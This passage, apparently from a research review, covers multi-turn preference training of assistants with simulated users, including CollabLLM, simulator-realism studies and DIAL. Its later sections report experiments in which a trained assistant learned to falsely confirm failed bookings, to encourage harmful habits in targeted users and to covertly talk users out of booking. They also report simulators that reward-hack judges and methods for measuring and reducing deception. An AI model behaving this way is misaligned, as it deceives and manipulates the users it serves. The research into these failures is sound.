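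The DMPO row combines scores from two experiments. The science scores come from the clean setting, but the household scores, 43.3 and 55.0, come from the noisy one, where the rejected conversations included garbled text. Zhao and colleagues compare these household scores with ETO's 68.6 and 72.4 and conclude that DMPO does badly on household tasks. On the same noisy data, ordinary DPO scored 47.4 and 54.0, so the data probably explains most of the gap. Zhao and colleagues also caption all the results as averages of five runs, but Shi and colleagues ran three.

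### What to report about a baseline

A score for multi-turn DPO is hard to interpret without the following details:

- The source of the conversations, including which model wrote each side and whether the policy being trained wrote any of them.
- The pairing rule and the number of pairs that remained after filtering.
- The exact loss, with any turn weights or extra terms, and whether the reference policy moved between rounds.
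- The number of rounds and the rule for choosing the final model. If the new method trains on fresh replies, the baseline should have a version that does too.
- Any information available to only one method, such as a reference solution or a graded reward, with a test that removes it or gives it to both.
- The settings tried for each method and the tasks used to choose between them.
- The score of the common starting model. A baseline that began from a weaker model can look worse even if its training added more.
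- The result of every run. With three seeds, an average and a standard deviation cannot distinguish an unstable method from one failed run.
- The origin of every copied score, down to the particular experiment, since one paper may report the same method under several conditions.

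## Do gains with simulated users carry over to people?

Most of the comparisons so far involve no people. One model plays the user, another scores the conversation, and the method that scores highest counts as the best. An assistant trained this way can disappoint people because they respond differently from the simulator, or because the score rewards something they do not want.

Simulated users can respond very differently from people. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, *MIMESIS* reports that an agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users and 82 to 84% when leading commercial models played the user. Two small models with no training for the role instead lowered the success rate by about 15 points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100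 for resemblance to human behaviour and feedback, while people scored 92.7.

Simulated users can still be useful for training even if they are easier or harder to satisfy than real people. If a simulator raises every assistant's score by the same amount, the better assistant still scores higher. Few researchers have tested the important question, which is whether people prefer the assistant that training produces.

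### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating what follows it. Their multiturn-aware reward is the reply's Q-value, except that the simulation stops after at most w further turns. In the main experiments, w is 2 and the average covers three simulated continuations. The reward for a conversation has three parts:

R = task score − min( λ · tokens, 1 ) + interactivity

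The task score compares the final answer or document with a reference. The middle term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write. For coding and mathematics, λ = 0.0005, so the penalty is 0.5 for 1,000 tokens and stops growing at 2,000. A language model judges interactivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given the goal and instructed to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. For the offline data, GPT-4o writes several replies at each turn, and the rewards determine which are chosen and which rejected. The conversation then continues from the chosen reply. The two replies in each pair therefore share a history, and the loss covers one assistant turn.

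Wu and colleagues trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for each task, using 500 conversations per task. They trained two only on the offline data, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DPO. They made the other two by training the fine-tuned model further with PPO and the DPO model further with online DPO, using rewards for each model's own replies. The baselines were the original model with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions. Each cell below gives the task score followed by the interactivity score, both out of 100.

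| Model | Writing documents | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 / 46.0 | 9.3 / 22.0 | 11.0 / 44.0 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 / 62.0 | 11.0 / 33.7 | 12.5 / 46.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 / 68.0 | 11.7 / 42.0 | 13.5 / 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 / 78.0 | 14.0 / 40.7 | 13.0 / 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 / 82.0 | 12.3 / 46.7 | 15.5 / 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 / 92.0 | 13.0 / 52.0 | 16.5 / 60.0 |

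Online DPO beats offline DPO in every cell of the table, but it also had more training. PPO has higher task scores for documents and coding but lower ones for mathematics, so no single algorithm is best throughout.

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the prompted model. The absolute gains were 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. On the 200 mathematics problems, 4 points means eight more correct answers. Interactivity rose much more, but the training reward includes interactivity, and the same model played the user in training and testing.

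In an ablation on the document task, rewards based on simulated continuations gave better results than rewards for the immediate reply, and longer look-ahead windows generally helped. The model trained on coding also asked more clarifying questions on a new task, the reading-comprehension dataset Abg-CoQA. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

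In the human study, 201 people recruited online each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. They did not know which one they were using. Of the CollabLLM users, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those using the original model, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6%. CollabLLM users also finished 10.4% faster than users of the original model and 15.6% faster than users of the prompted model.

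The reported 17.6% rise in satisfaction matches the percentage-point gap between the two shares of very good ratings. All these percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people, which would give the gap a standard error of about 9 points. The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while one CollabLLM user had to repeat information.

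The study required at least eight turns. This may favour an assistant that asks questions, because participants who were satisfied with the first draft could not stop there. The study also compared CollabLLM only with models given no further training. The results show that training with a simulated user can help people, but not whether the look-ahead was responsible, since no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards.

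### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues kept the starting assistant, judges and algorithm fixed and changed only the simulated user. The assistant was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO in conversations of up to five exchanges. They built four simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest role-played a user from a prompt. Another also role-played but took its opening message from a real user, and a third had a personality, such as being impatient. They fine-tuned the fourth on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

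They tested the assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for a good reply. They also recruited 283 people to do the same kinds of writing task as in the CollabLLM study. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose one at each turn. All figures below are percentages.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins over the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins over the untrained assistant, people |
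|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | – | – |
| Role-play | 53.6 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Role-play, real opening message | 56.6 | 59.9 | – |
| Role-play, personality | 57.7 | 61.3 | – |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5 | 68.4 | 58.1 |

People showed no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the simplest simulator (the 95% interval for the trained assistant's win rate was 46.5 to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one, and chose it over the role-play version in 57.3% of comparisons.

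Testing only with the role-playing user would have hidden this difference. In those conversations, the judges gave the untrained assistant 68.5, the assistant trained with the role-playing user 88.5, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with the role-playing user scored 72.9 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with revealed a difference that people also noticed, and it cost much less than a human study.

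Using a larger model did not make role-play much more useful. Checklist satisfaction was 57.7% with the original role-playing simulator that was given personalities, and 57.5% and 59.2% when newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters took its place. Satisfaction rose more with size when the simulators were fine-tuned, reaching 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas fine-tuning a larger model captures more of how people write.

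The gains also varied by task. Compared with the simplest role-play, the fine-tuned simulator raised checklist satisfaction by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on how the assistant handles the user.

The role-play result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, whose simulator had a very similar prompt. But CollabLLM used a larger assistant, and its training could compare each draft with a finished article, while Suh and colleagues trained on general requests with only model judges. The human studies also differed. CollabLLM's participants rated a whole conversation with one assistant. Participants in the later study compared individual replies and continued from the one they preferred, so a conversation could mix replies from both assistants. A question that would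 only help later in the conversation could lose to a polished draft. Role-play can therefore be good enough for some training, but an assistant's success with a simulated user is poor evidence that it will succeed with people.

### Simulators with human habits and opinions

*MIMESIS* goes further in imitating people. It trains a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and people's reports of why they wrote each message, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits, such as shifting the requirements or refusing to answer a clarifying question. The simulator scored 94.0 on a measure of how closely simulated conversations follow human ones, compared with 80.6 for the best commercial model.

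The researchers trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both with nine other simulators in eight environments. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for the other. Its advantage ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points across the nine test simulators. This is good evidence that it did not merely learn the quirks of one simulator. But all nine tests used the same trained agents, so we can't learn much from them about how results vary between training runs.

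Adding coaching raised the average to 31.1. After each conversation, a coach model reads the simulator's private thoughts and next message, then writes a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. A copy of the agent scores the original reply again with the note in view, and each token receives the weight

weight = σ( β · log [ π(token | history, note) / π(token | history) ] )

An extra supervised loss gives more weight to tokens that the note makes more probable. The agent never receives the notes when it is in use. This weighting helps only if the simulator's thoughts resemble those of real users, and *MIMESIS* did not test its trained agents with people.

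In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) have the simulator also judge the assistant. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden assessment that includes its thoughts, a reaction and a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on about 239,000 such assessments, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for real WildChat conversations.

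In 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were closer (0.38 and 0.34). Even the better simulators are therefore rather weak predictors of whether a particular person was satisfied.

The trained assistants differed less. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench checklist items before training, and these percentages afterwards:

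| Simulator | Separate judge | Simulator's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 40.6 | – |
| Fine-tuned with hidden assessments | 41.1 | 41.4 |

Training with any of the simulators produced almost all the improvement. The gaps between simulators are only 1 to 2 points, and the standard deviations, which cover repeated sampling but not repeated training, are as high as 1. Every training conversation opened with a real user's message. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Suh and colleagues, who found that adding real openings to role-play raised satisfaction by 3 points. The clearer benefit was a 55% reduction in computation from using the simulator's ratings instead of a 14-billion-parameter judge.

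Across these studies, realism mattered most in open-ended tasks and when the alternative was a cooperative role-player that wrote every message. For example, the calibrated simulator discussed earlier repaired performance in document editing but added little in mathematics tutoring. Making the simulated user more varied can also help, even without human data. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained one agent with a simulated user at a temperature of 0.1 and another at 1.0. The agent trained with the more predictable user, at 0.1, earned rising rewards in training while its performance with other models got worse, whereas the agent trained at 1.0 stayed robust.

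### Learning to please the user instead of helping

Even a perfectly realistic simulator would leave the problem of what to reward. Suppose the Lisbon booking fails because of a technical error that the user cannot see. The user may give a bad rating to an assistant that admits the error and thank one that claims success. Judging the whole conversation does not prevent this mistake, because the user discovers the missing ticket only after the conversation ends.

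Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a booking task of this kind. In their other tasks, users sought support for a harmful habit, asked whether to try something risky, or raised political questions. The starting assistant was a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each round of training had three steps:

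1. The current assistant talked to simulated users, who rated its messages.
2. The software added up the ratings in each conversation and kept the best and worst sixteenth of the conversations.
3. KTO made replies from the best conversations more probable and replies from the worst less probable.

Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also encouraged harmful habits when users wanted encouragement, and left out the drawbacks of risky choices. When only 2% of the users seeking support rewarded such encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else, so its behaviour with that 2% would barely affect an average over all users.

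The usual safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety data improved scores on safety benchmarks but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the assistant from falsely confirming bookings. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which is harder to detect.

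The experiment shows what a model can learn when harmful replies earn good ratings. It does not show how often real users give such ratings, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to give them. The conversations also had only one or two assistant turns. In trials with up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Williams and colleagues expect better algorithms to make the problem worse, but they have not shown this in long conversations.

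Replacing simulated users with real ones would not remove the incentive to flatter. If some people rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter, and so does a model trained with a simulator that imitates those people accurately. More realistic users therefore help only if the reward measures what is good for the user as well as how the user reacts.

### Adding a penalty for false beliefs

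Defenders of conversation-level training can reply that the same tools can teach honesty. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. With n replies by the speaker,

misalignment = ( Σ |truth − final belief| − Σ |truth − initial belief| ) / n

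Each sum covers the facts that matter to the listener. Suppose a Lisbon hotel is central and quiet but has no lift and no free cancellation. The user starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of the four features, so the initial error is 2. After four replies by a pushy assistant, the beliefs are 1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, so the error is 2.2 and the misalignment is 0.05. If the assistant instead admits the drawbacks and the last two beliefs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, the error is 0.8 and the misalignment is −0.3.

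This measure captures misleading impressions created without any false statement. In 60 dialogues rated by 20 people, it correlated with their judgements of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive messages. One weakness as a training target is that it divides by n, so a speaker can get a lower score by talking for longer while leaving the listener with the same false beliefs.

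Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a simulated buyer to visit a house. The table gives average scores, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model or training | Task reward | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, filtered data | 0.52 | 0.25 |
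| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO against misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO cut misalignment by 78% relative to the instruction-tuned model. The task reward fell by about a quarter, although the researchers say task performance did not suffer significantly. Some loss may be an appropriate result of honesty, since a buyer who knows the truth may have good reason not to buy. Yet supervised fine-tuning on filtered data roughly halved misalignment without lowering the reward.

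In the KTO run for task reward, the reward went down and misalignment hardly changed from the base model, so the run does not show that training a model to persuade teaches it to deceive. Ordinary instruction tuning also had mixed effects. After it, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was more misleading when selling a house (0.67, up from 0.20) and less misleading when giving nutrition advice (0.33, down from 0.52).

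A model estimated the buyer's beliefs in both training and the test. The human ratings covered dialogues by existing models, so they do not show whether people would find the PPO model more honest. The method also needs a list of the relevant facts, which is hard to supply for most conversations, though easy for an invented house.

### Are fixed pairs harder to exploit?

Another defence is to run DPO in separate rounds, training on a fixed set of pairs, rather than optimise continuously against a reward model. In *DIAL* (2025), Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues argue that a continuously optimised policy eventually finds patterns that score well without being good, and that training in rounds naturally prevents this reward hacking. They also consider a comparison between two specific messages more reliable than an absolute score.

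Their method trains the simulated user rather than the assistant. The application is a mental health chatbot, and a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell simulated conversations from real ones. Each round then works as follows:

1. The simulator holds conversations with chatbots, and a new discriminator trains on these and on real conversations.
2. Every simulated user message receives a reward equal to the change it causes in the log-odds that the conversation is real. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the reward is −1.39.
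3. For the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives, and the best becomes the chosen reply.
4. The software keeps a pair only if the chosen message has a positive reward and the rejected one a negative reward.
5. DPO updates the simulator, with the previous version as the reference policy.

After three rounds, members of the team picked the real conversation from a pair 55% of the time, down from 67% before the first round. The simulator also became more useful for testing. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between problem rates with simulated and real users rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds, then fell to 0.78 after three. This supports the broader argument that a simulator can help developers rank chatbots even if it can be distinguished from people. However, Zhu and colleagues leave training chatbots with the simulator to future work.

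These results show that the procedure works, but the paper doesn't compare it with PPO or another live-reward method. Other studies support its premise. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators trained by reinforcement learning learned within 75 steps to exploit a fixed discriminator by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), simulators gained rewards from a 3-billion-parameter judge by repeating earlier messages and asking needless questions. These tricks were less effective on a much stronger judge.

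These results don't isolate the benefit of fixed pairs. The remedy in the first of those studies was to retrain the discriminator periodically while keeping the live reward. DIAL also trains a new discriminator in every round, using real conversations, so its success could come from the updated discriminator rather than from the fixed pairs.

The manipulation experiment is stronger evidence against the claim. Williams and colleagues used KTO rather than DPO pairs, but they also trained on fixed batches in separate rounds, and the assistant still learned to lie. A fixed batch stops the policy from finding new exploits during an update. But if a few lies in the batch earned good ratings, the update makes lying more common, and the next batch contains more lies to reward.

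Separate rounds let developers inspect the data and correct the judge before the next update. DIAL can do this because real conversations are available to correct its discriminator. Correcting simulated travellers who reward a false booking confirmation would require someone to check whether the ticket exists.
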